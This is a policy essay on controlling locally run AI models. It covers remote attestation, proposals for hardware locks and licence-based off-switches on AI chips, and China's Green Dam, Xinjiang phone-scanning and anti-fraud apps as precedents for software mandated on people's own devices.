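Spoiling suspicious output would not work well for AI either. Herley and colleagues could rely on a banknote having to look nearly perfect, unlike a picture of a forest. A computer could slow down suspicious AI jobs, but instructions for making a weapon are just as useful if they take an hour to appear. The delay would mostly annoy people running long, harmless calculations.

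### How many failures are acceptable?

The banknote block can miss many fakes without great harm. People in the United States passed $102 million in fake notes in fiscal 2023, or about 30 cents per resident by Judson's calculation. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group calls the system only one layer of protection. If a fake gets past the printer, a cashier may notice the wrong paper or a missing watermark, and Judson reports that counterfeit notes rarely survive more than a couple of transactions.

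Suppose a block stops 99% of attempts. If people try to print 10,000 fake $20 notes, 100 get through and the public loses $2,000. If ten people try to start a pandemic with a local model, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets past the block, and a higher chance if they look for software without it. Later defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, might still stop them, but a block that people can remove from their own computers would add little.

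The abuse-image generators that Britain has voted to outlaw are probably the closest match to banknotes. Almost nobody has a lawful use for one, software companies would lose nothing by refusing to load it, and preventing even some of the images would be worthwhile. But the block would rely on a list of known files, and if new generators are as quick to make as the celebrity models on Civitai, offenders could produce them much faster than anyone could list them.

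## What would trusted hardware and remote attestation add?

The owner of a computer can remove a program that blocks forbidden AI models. Remote attestation can detect this, because a chip in the device sends another party cryptographic proof of which software the device started. Banks, game companies and cloud customers already rely on it. Attestation could make a restriction much harder to evade on new machines, but it would do little about old ones. It would also give whoever ran it power over what software other people use.

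### How a device proves what it is running

The usual method has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a security chip, which can sign messages with the key but never reveals it. A certificate from the manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the computer starts, each piece of software computes the hash (fingerprint) of the next piece before handing over control. The chip adds each hash to a running value: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece). Nothing can set this value back without a restart, so software that loads later can't erase the record of what loaded earlier.
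3. The verifier, which might be a company or a government, sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the running value together with the random number, which proves that the report is new and not a recording from before the owner changed something.
5. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the value on its list of approved states. If it finds the value, it grants a service, such as a login or a key to decrypt a file.

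Suppose the approved operating system blocks banned model files. The verifier learns that a computer is running this system but sees none of the owner's files or prompts. If the owner removes the check, the hash changes and the verifier can withhold the service. The chip's key could let a verifier recognise the same machine each time, although cryptographers have designed attestation schemes that hide the chip's identity.

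Attestation can also prove that spying software is running. If the approved system sent every prompt to the police, the police could use attestation to confirm that the owner had not switched this off. The list of approved software can exclude harmless software too. For example, someone who compiles their own version of Linux gets a value that is not on any list.

Remote attestation has two further problems when applied to local AI. First, it can restrict people only if the verifier can withhold something they need. A bank can refuse a login, but a person running a downloaded model offline needs no outside service, so a government would have to tie the check to something else, such as internet access or the chip's permission to run. Second, an approved copy of Windows will run almost any program its owner installs, including one that runs a banned model. To prevent that, the operating system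 would have to reject unapproved programs, as a games console does.

### The dispute over trusted computing

In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to design a standard security chip for PCs. In 2002 Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan, code-named Palladium, to create a protected area inside Windows where outsiders could verify that nobody had altered a program. This would have let film and music companies send files that only approved players could open.

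Ross Anderson, the Cambridge computer scientist who later co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, attacked both projects in a widely read FAQ. He argued that they would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. He warned that a system that could remotely delete pirated songs could also delete documents that a court or a company disliked. A list of banned AI models would work in much the same way.

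Microsoft largely abandoned Palladium within a few years, but the security chip survived. On PCs it has mostly been used for the owner's benefit, for instance to protect the key to an encrypted disk. Anderson's prediction was therefore too pessimistic about PCs, though it fits phones better.

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request proof that a visitor's browser and device were genuine, to help detect bots and cheating. The engineers suggested that browsers withhold this proof in a small share of cases so that no site could require it. Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers objected that websites could use the system to exclude unfamiliar browsers or operating systems. Google dropped the proposal that November and turned to a narrower version for media inside Android apps.

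### How much of an endpoint regime already exists?

Most of the hardware is already in place. Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires the security chip, which is often part of the main processor. Employers can use the chip to check a laptop before letting it onto their network, and the game Valorant won't run on Windows 11 unless the chip is on. But Microsoft doesn't require home users to prove to a government what software they are running, and they can still install Linux.

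Phones are closer to a complete system. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity let an app's maker check that the app is genuine, and Google's service also checks the device. Many banking apps don't work on a phone whose owner has modified the operating system. The developers of GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for security, complain that apps using Google's stricter checks also reject it. Apple can also stop an app from running on iPhones by revoking the app's certificate.

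In data centres, confidential computing protects customers by keeping their data encrypted so that even the operator can't read it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature, and can attest to its state. Since 2024 Apple has applied the same idea to its AI servers, and an iPhone will send a request only to a server that proves it is running software Apple has made public.

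A regime for local AI would still need a law, a list of approved software, and PCs that reject everything else. The last would be the biggest change, because the PC would no longer be a machine on which anyone can write and run a program.

### Locks for AI chips

Several proposals would put the check in the AI chip itself, so that changing the operating system would not remove it. The most detailed, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that sees everything entering and leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" could certify, for example, that a model took less than a set amount of computation to train, without revealing the model or the data. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking any training run above a limit.

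A government might want to be able to switch such a chip off. The owner could block a stop signal, so Petrie and colleagues use a licence that expires. The chip works only while its licence is valid, and the authority disables it by not renewing the licence. The authority doesn't need to see what the chip is doing.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block checks the signature on a licence, and a random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. At 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The owner can carry the licence to the chip on a disk, so the chip never has to go online. A chip whose licence runs out might stop completely or, in a scheme from the research organisation RAND, slow to 1% of its normal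 speed.

Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than

300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem nearer without faking the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that companies could use such checks to show they had not passed chips to someone under export controls. For a gaming PC, knowing the country would say nothing about which model it was running.

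Fixed chip sets would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a few other authorised chips. One proposal would limit other traffic to less than one gigabyte a second. At about that speed, sending a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 17 minutes. This delay would make ordinary training impractically slow, but it would matter much less for methods like DiLoCo, which share updates far less often.

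Ansari rated how close these ideas are to use. "Near-term" means that they need engineering work but no basic research.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Attestation using existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
| Location checks by timing | Near-term in software |
| Counting computation on the chip | Needs research and development |
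| Off-switches and expiring licences in hardware | Needs research and development |
| Limits on chip-to-chip links, built into the chip | Speculative |

He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If they started now, it would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Several years before then, gaming PCs may already be able to run a model as capable as today's best open-weight one. AI could speed up the design work, but people would still have to replace their machines.

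### Would the locks go into home computers?

The designers of these hardware controls mostly don't want to put them in home computers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt as long as nobody could stockpile them for large clusters. Inspectors might ask a random sample of distributors to show that their cards had gone to ordinary customers. Petrie and colleagues add that restricting small-scale computation is largely futile, because people with bad intentions can always find some unrestricted hardware.

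But part of the case for the exemption depends on models staying closed. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people could use gaming cards to run and fine-tune models. They expect the risk to be limited because such people would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models if locked chips protected them. Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish the weights of their powerful models. As long as that continues, locked chips in data centres can't keep such models off home computers.

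Aarne and Petrie suggest that if gaming cards turn out to be a serious danger, manufacturers could be encouraged to make most consumer AI chips more like those in games consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software. A small tax on general-purpose chips or on fast networking could encourage this change without a ban. Plan A's fallback, described in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, is to redesign consumer chips so they can't train AI.

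A chip that can't train models might still run them, so Plan A's redesign wouldn't prevent misuse of a model someone had already downloaded. It would also be hard to build, because training and running a model both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, as do many scientific programs. Nvidia tried something easier in 2021, selling gaming cards that slowed cryptocurrency mining, but users eventually got around the limit.

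### Local use with locked weights

Trusted hardware could also allow an option between a hosted model and an open one. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, and only with the safeguards running, an approach Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A hospital could then run a strong model in its own building without sending patient data to the developer, but it couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards.

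In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) hopes hardware controls can replace restrictions on open weights. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that many countries can't train their own models and depend on open weights to avoid relying on foreign companies, and that restricting the weights would also push users towards unsupervised services. Gomes would start with three rules for chips that support them: large training runs must leave a signed record, the most capable models may run only as approved copies on attested hardware, and chips must regularly prove that they comply. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some abilities but keep running.

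The second rule seems to restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes says these rules don't. If only approved copies of a frontier model can run, people can't freely copy it, and free copying is much of what makes a model open. Countries without their own AI industry might still prefer this to renting access from abroad, because their data would stay within their borders. But they would depend on whoever approved the copies.

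Locked weights also have to stay locked on every machine. If a million people had the model and one of them extracted the weights, that person could publish them for everyone, including people with ordinary gaming cards. Distributing the model more widely would give attackers more chances to do this.

### What a chip can't tell

The researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for these guarantees was much more private. Chips would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves, without sending anything to any authority, and nobody would need to know who owned the chips. In the report, Dalrymple and his three co-authors concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions.

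A chip can't detect what people intend, so it can't distinguish a security engineer from an attacker. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a simple detector might recognise some especially dangerous biological data. A chip could also run only approved models with their safeguards on. It would then not need to judge each request, but it would block everything the approving authority had not yet examined.

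Even telling AI training from other computing work is difficult. Ansari reports that software has identified training in data centres with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it. At the same error rate, it would misjudge five million out of 100 million gaming PCs.

When the chip can't be used to determine whether a use is allowed, someone else has to decide, and that person needs information about what the owner is doing. A lock that at first only restricted use would then also require reporting on the owner's activity.

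### Old machines and determined attackers

No law can add a guarantee processor to the hundreds of millions of PCs that people already own. Aarne and Petrie consider a recall of consumer graphics cards impractical, but they think governments could take a census of data-centre chips and recall some for modification, because a few large companies own most of those chips.

Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, in which governments set stricter standards for new products and waited for the old ones to disappear. Suppose owners replace one PC in seven each year, and every new PC has the lock. After five years 46% of PCs would still lack it, and after ten years 21%. That would be good progress against pollution, because each old car does only a little harm, but it would do little to stop someone planning a mass killing, who needs only one old computer. Old computers also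 become more capable as developers fit better models into the same memory.

Someone who has a locked chip at home can also attack it physically. Ansari considers three kinds of attacker. Existing methods should in principle stop most of what companies trying to avoid rules would attempt. Well-funded groups that aren't states could attack some chips with equipment they can buy, and a government could take a chip apart in a laboratory or tamper with its manufacture. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in ordinary processors, including Intel's. In a later paper on controlling inference, Ansari found none of twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that was running the models itself.

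Ansari argues that the locks need only make an attack cost more than complying or leave evidence for inspectors. That makes sense for a treaty between governments, because inspectors can look for broken seals and count the chips in a data centre. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way for rival states to check existing data centres without agreeing on a chip they both trust. At home, evidence of tampering is useless unless somebody comes to look. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of each device's owner and location. Applied to gaming PCs, that would mean inspecting people's homes despite the locks.

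### Who would control the off-switch?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. Days earlier, Chinese officials had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in a chip it sold in China, and a bill in the US Congress would have required location checks on exported AI chips. Reber argued that hackers and hostile states would find and use any built-in switch. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption that the government could unlock. Researchers found flaws in it. He also rejected comparisons with the feature that lets people find or wipe a lost phone, because the owner controls that feature.

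Supporters of the bill reply that a location check isn't a kill switch, because it can show an exporter that a chip has moved without giving anyone the power to disable it. By the end of 2025, Nvidia itself had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location. The newer designs also address part of Reber's objection to secret backdoors, since Petrie and colleagues want their design to be public and open to inspection by every country that relies on it.

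His objection is much stronger against compulsory licences. A public design can still have flaws. If one authority signs the licences for millions of chips, anyone who steals its key or disrupts its work could affect all of them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable. China would share this worry about American control, which is why Plan A would let either government halt the chips in both countries' data centres.

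Governments could abuse such a system without breaking into it, for example by refusing licences to a newspaper, a political opponent or a competitor of a favoured company. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, record every decision in a log that outsiders can audit, give civil-society groups a formal role, and make the powers expire unless lawmakers renew them. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent minimum of permitted computing, which they compare to a bill of rights. Under this minimum, a chip without a licence could still run approved models or work in a small cluster.

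The permanent minimum would protect home users best, since nearly all their computing is small in scale. But it would also protect anyone misusing a small model, and nobody could reliably correct a mistake in it later. The other rules could still change. Dalrymple wanted chips that could never accept an update requiring them to report on their owners. He and his colleagues now think engineers probably can't build this into early versions, and that governments might not agree to bind themselves even if engineers could.

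## What happened when China put monitoring software on private devices?

The Chinese government has tried several times to put its own software on people's computers and phones. In 2009 it failed to get a filter onto every new PC. From 2017 police had more success with phones in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Police there could stop people in the street and check their phones.

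| Software | Whose devices | How officials got it installed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Dam, 2009 | Buyers of new PCs, later only schools and internet cafes | An order to PC makers | Restriction and monitoring |
| Jingwang Weishi, 2017 | Phone owners in Xinjiang | Police checks in public places | Reporting |
| BXAQ, examined in 2019 | Travellers at a border crossing | Officers took the phone and installed it | Reporting |
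| National Anti-Fraud Centre, 2021 | Over 200 million phones across China | Pressure from police, employers, colleges and landlords | Restriction and reporting |

### A filter for every new PC

In May 2009 China's industry ministry ordered that every PC sold in mainland China after July 1 come with Green Dam Youth Escort, a filter meant to protect children from pornography. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009) explains that the order applied to both Chinese and foreign manufacturers, which had sold nearly 40 million computers in China the year before. They would have to report monthly to the government how many computers they had shipped with the filter.

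The order was weaker than it sounded. According to OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, a study by university researchers, it set out no penalties for manufacturers who disobeyed and left unclear whether they had to install the program or could just include it on a CD. Buyers could switch the filter off or uninstall it with a password, so anyone who knew how to remove Green Dam could have avoided endpoint surveillance. The government was relying on most people to leave the default settings alone.

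Green Dam was unusually intrusive for those who kept it. It blocked websites by address and keyword, and it read what people typed in other programs. If someone typed the web address of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, into a text editor, Green Dam closed the editor. It also logged every website anyone visited on the computer, even if they cleared their browser's history. The researchers saw no sign that the log left the computer, but warned that a small automatic update could change that.

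Green Dam also did poorly at blocking pornography, its official purpose. The researchers visited many pornographic sites, but the only picture they saw it block was a photograph of a face in a news article. Typing the first letter of a banned address could shut the browser down if that address was in its history. A June update removed most of the pornography filtering but still blocked political and religious sites. The researchers thought this was probably a mistake.

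Green Dam also put its users at risk. *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) reports that less than 12 hours of testing showed that any website could take control of a computer running the program. Green Dam set aside a fixed amount of memory for each web address, and a long enough address would overflow that space and let an attacker run their own code. A similar flaw affected the files that updated its lists of banned sites, so anyone who could impersonate the update server could install malicious software. The developers fixed the first flaw within days, but the researchers found another in about an hour. If the order had worked, the same flaws would have been on tens of millions of new machines a year.

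### Opposition and retreat

Many people in China objected openly. In online surveys by four popular Chinese websites, more than four in five respondents said they would not use the software or would uninstall it. Two law scholars wrote to the government, arguing that only computers used by children needed a filter, and lawyers filed requests for information about how officials had chosen the product. Even the state-run China Daily criticised the plan. Abroad, 19 trade associations asked the ministry to reconsider, and the US government suggested that the order might break world trade rules.

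The ministry postponed the plan the day before it was due to start. In August the minister, Li Yizhong, said the idea that every new computer needed Green Dam was "a misunderstanding" caused by badly written rules, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China drops Green Dam web-filtering system* (2009). Shanghai Daily's *Ministry steps down on cyber porn filter* quotes him as saying it was "not a good idea to make it mandatory considering the situation now".

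Schools and internet cafes still had to install Green Dam, but even there the order worked poorly. Internet News' *Another Nail in the Coffin for Green Dam?* reports that one Beijing school removed the software from most of its computers because it clashed with the school's administrative software. Local education officials said they were caught between government orders and complaints from schools. In October 2009, OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* described other schools and cafes that had never installed the software or had removed it.

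We can't tell whether the plan failed mainly because of bad software, public anger or foreign pressure. A better program would have met less resistance from schools, so the failure doesn't prove that a universal mandate is impossible. According to a US diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, industry representatives would not rule out the government bringing back similar controls later.

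### Police checks in Xinjiang

In 2017 police in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, announced an Android app called Jingwang Weishi, or "Clean Net Guard". They described it as software for "self-inspection" and set a goal of "full coverage" in removing violent and terrorist recordings, according to a translation of their notice in the online encyclopedia article *Jingwang Weishi*.

Police made sure that people installed the software. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App* reports that they spot-checked phones in the street. In BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App*, a Uyghur writer says an officer at a petrol station searched his wife's phone and then installed an app that she believes was Jingwang Weishi. The officer told her it would help police find her if she met any criminals. Her husband said she was "in no position to refuse".

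The Open Technology Fund, an American body that supports internet freedom, paid for a technical audit of the version in circulation that autumn. The app worked as follows:

1. It recorded the phone's number, model and unique identifiers.
2. It searched the phone's storage for 19 types of file, mostly video, audio, pictures and text, and computed a hash of each.
3. It compared the hashes with a list of banned files, which it could update from a server.
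4. If it found a match, it asked the owner to delete the file and sent the file's name, size and hash to the server.
5. It sent the phone's identifiers whether or not it had found anything.

The code the auditors published shows that the app sent details of only the matching files, although BuzzFeed News reported that it sent details of every file on the phone. The identifiers would still have let the authorities build a list of phones that had run the scan. The app sent all this without encryption, so other people on the same network could have read or altered it.

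The app scanned only while it was open on the screen. It had permission to start by itself when the phone was switched on, but the auditors found no code that used this permission. An owner could therefore easily limit the scanning by installing the app to satisfy the police and then rarely opening it.

### What was on the list?

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023) used a leaked police database to show that police in Urumqi, a city of 3.5 million people, searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018. They may not always have used this app. The police compared the phones' contents with a master list of 50,000 files that they considered violent or terrorist, and flagged people for interrogation.

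According to China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation*, the searches found matching files on about 1,400 phones. That is

1,400 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 0.12%

or about one phone in 860. Among the matched files, 57% appeared to be common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. Only 9% contained explicit violence and 4% called for violence, according to Gizmodo.

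The software probably did what the police wanted. Innocent people came under suspicion because officials had put ordinary religious recordings on the list of files it scanned for, so a more accurate scanner would not have helped them.

### Phones at the border

Police used a more intrusive app, BXAQ, on travellers, apparently foreigners at a border crossing. The security company Cure53 analysed it for the Open Technology Fund in *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "BXAQ"* (2019). The app copied all of a phone's contacts, calendar entries, call records and text messages, listed its installed apps, and compared the files on its memory card with another list of hashes.

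Cure53 inferred from the app's code that an officer would take the unlocked phone, install the app, connect the phone to a police Wi-Fi network and upload the data to a local server. The officer would then uninstall the app, leaving only a small encrypted file with the date of the scan. The file may have been meant to help officers at a later check.

An officer ran the whole process, so the traveller could not keep the app closed or remove it. The method also required no cooperation from phone makers or app stores. But it showed the police only what was on the phone at the time of the search, so anything the traveller did afterwards would stay private until the next search.

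### From the phone to the police database

A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, put such data to much more serious use. According to Radio Free Asia, IJOP combined police reports and checkpoint records with banking and health records, and flagged people it rated as possible threats. It also had an app, but this was for police officers, who used it to file reports and receive instructions.

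Data from scanned phones may have gone into this platform. Cure53 quotes a memo saying that the same server hosted the BXAQ, Jingwang Weishi and IJOP apps. The shared server suggests a connection but doesn't prove that police combined the data.

The platform flagged a lot of lawful behaviour. Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019) reports that police in Xinjiang commonly detained people for things that broke no Chinese law, such as buying a new SIM card or growing a beard. The organisation later obtained a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, and its *China* (2020) concludes that the system had selected people arbitrarily. Someone whose phone contained a banned recording therefore risked detention as well as losing the file.

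### How voluntary was the anti-fraud app?

In March 2021 the Ministry of Public Security released the National Anti-Fraud Centre app, which blocks suspicious calls and warns users about scams. By September it was on more than 200 million phones, according to finews.asia's *China Taps Anti-Scam App to Track User Access to Financial News*. That is about one phone for every seven people in China. The ministry only recommended the app, but many local agencies required their employees and others they dealt with, such as students and tenants, to install it.

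Pressure to install the app varied. Chen, writing in a student magazine at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, interviewed a 20-year-old whom police in Foshan had detained for two hours after he refused to show them whether he had it. His college told students to send in screenshots proving they had installed the app, but nothing happened to him when he refused. At a university in Shenzhen, the student union offered prizes to people who downloaded the app, then stopped promoting it after students complained about privacy. A student there said police officers each had a quota of at least five downloads.

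Tibetans seem to have had less choice. The telecoms website Commsrisk quotes a Human Rights Watch account of police making people download the app at checkpoints and compulsory meetings. Some Tibetans resisted by downloading it only when they needed it, such as before a long journey.

The app seemed to have far more access than it needed to warn users about scams. It required 29 permissions, including permission to read and delete incoming messages, and users had to enter their identity number and home address. Under its privacy policy, quoted by Quartz, personal information would not be disclosed without consent, except for national security.

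Some evidence suggests that police also used the anti-fraud app to watch for contact with foreigners. A Shanghai user told the Financial Times that police contacted him after he visited an American financial news service and asked whether he had contacts abroad, according to Slashdot's *China Uses Anti-fraud App To Track Access To Overseas Financial News Sites*. He thought they were genuinely worried about foreign scams, but he deleted the app afterwards. Chinese state media defended the app, and Global Times' *Popular Chinese anti-fraud app slammed by Western media* (2021) says users had praised its timely and accurate warnings.

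Reports that the app detects software for getting around China's internet censorship are harder to assess. The online discussion *"Anti-fraud" (反诈) spyware apps, phone inspections in China* (wkrp, 2024) quotes a phone repairer who said the app could do this, and describes a police text message telling someone to uninstall such software. But another participant received automatic warnings about a scam website while using an iPhone without the app. The phone network can evidently detect some activity without the app, so a warning doesn't show that the app detected anything. Auditors for the Open Technology Fund examined the iPhone version in 2022 but could not test most of its functions without a Chinese phone number.

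### Why phones were easier than PCs

Before Green Dam, Australia's government offered households a voluntary filter. They downloaded or ordered 137,000 copies, enough for about 2% of the country's more than six million internet subscribers. China's anti-fraud app spread far more widely, which suggests that official pressure can make a large difference, although some people installed the app willingly because they feared scams.

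The strongest pressure worked in person. People carry their phones past checkpoints and into police stations, so an officer can see within seconds whether an app is there. A desktop PC stays at home. Suppose a government wanted to inspect 100 million home PCs once a year, and each visit took an hour including travel. If an officer works 1,800 hours a year, it would need

100,000,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 56,000 officers

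A large country could manage that, but an owner could reinstall or unplug anything as soon as the officer left. Monthly visits would take about 670,000 officers, all entering people's homes.

Political power probably also mattered. Green Dam affected nearly everyone who bought a computer, including people the government did not want to anger, and it burdened large foreign companies. Uyghurs were much less likely to make the government back down. A mandate may therefore be easier to impose on a minority than on the whole population, which is a reason to worry about limited programmes too.

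### Did the purposes expand?

All of the programs did more than their official descriptions suggested, mostly from early on rather than because officials gradually added new targets. Green Dam blocked content about Falun Gong in the first version that outsiders tested. Police in Xinjiang treated religious recordings as terrorist material while the searches were still fairly new. The anti-fraud app was about six months old when users reported being questioned about foreign websites.

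Official descriptions that people could not check were therefore a bigger problem than slow expansion. Green Dam stored its lists in scrambled files, and owners of scanned phones in Xinjiang could not find out which recordings the hashes represented. These cases show that the technology makes such abuse possible, but they do not show that every government would use it this way, because independent courts and a free press would make abuse harder in a democracy.

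### Would this work for AI models?

None of these programs was built to find AI models, and China's rules on generative AI apply to service providers, not to people running models at home. Jingwang Weishi would have skipped a model file because it searched only for 19 types of media and text files, but adding another type would be easy. A desktop scanner reading 500 MB a second could hash gpt-oss-120b, which is about 65 GB, in a little over two minutes.

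Jingwang Weishi recognised only exact copies. That may be enough to find a recording that thousands of people have shared unchanged, but it would miss a model whose weights had been rounded. Green Dam ran only on Windows, so it could not have checked a PC running Linux.

We also can't tell from the searches in Urumqi how many banned files the police missed. One phone in 860 had a match, perhaps because few people had such recordings, most had already deleted them, or some kept them on a memory card at home. A state looking for a dangerous model would need to know which of these was true, because someone who had hidden a copy could put it back on a computer after the search.
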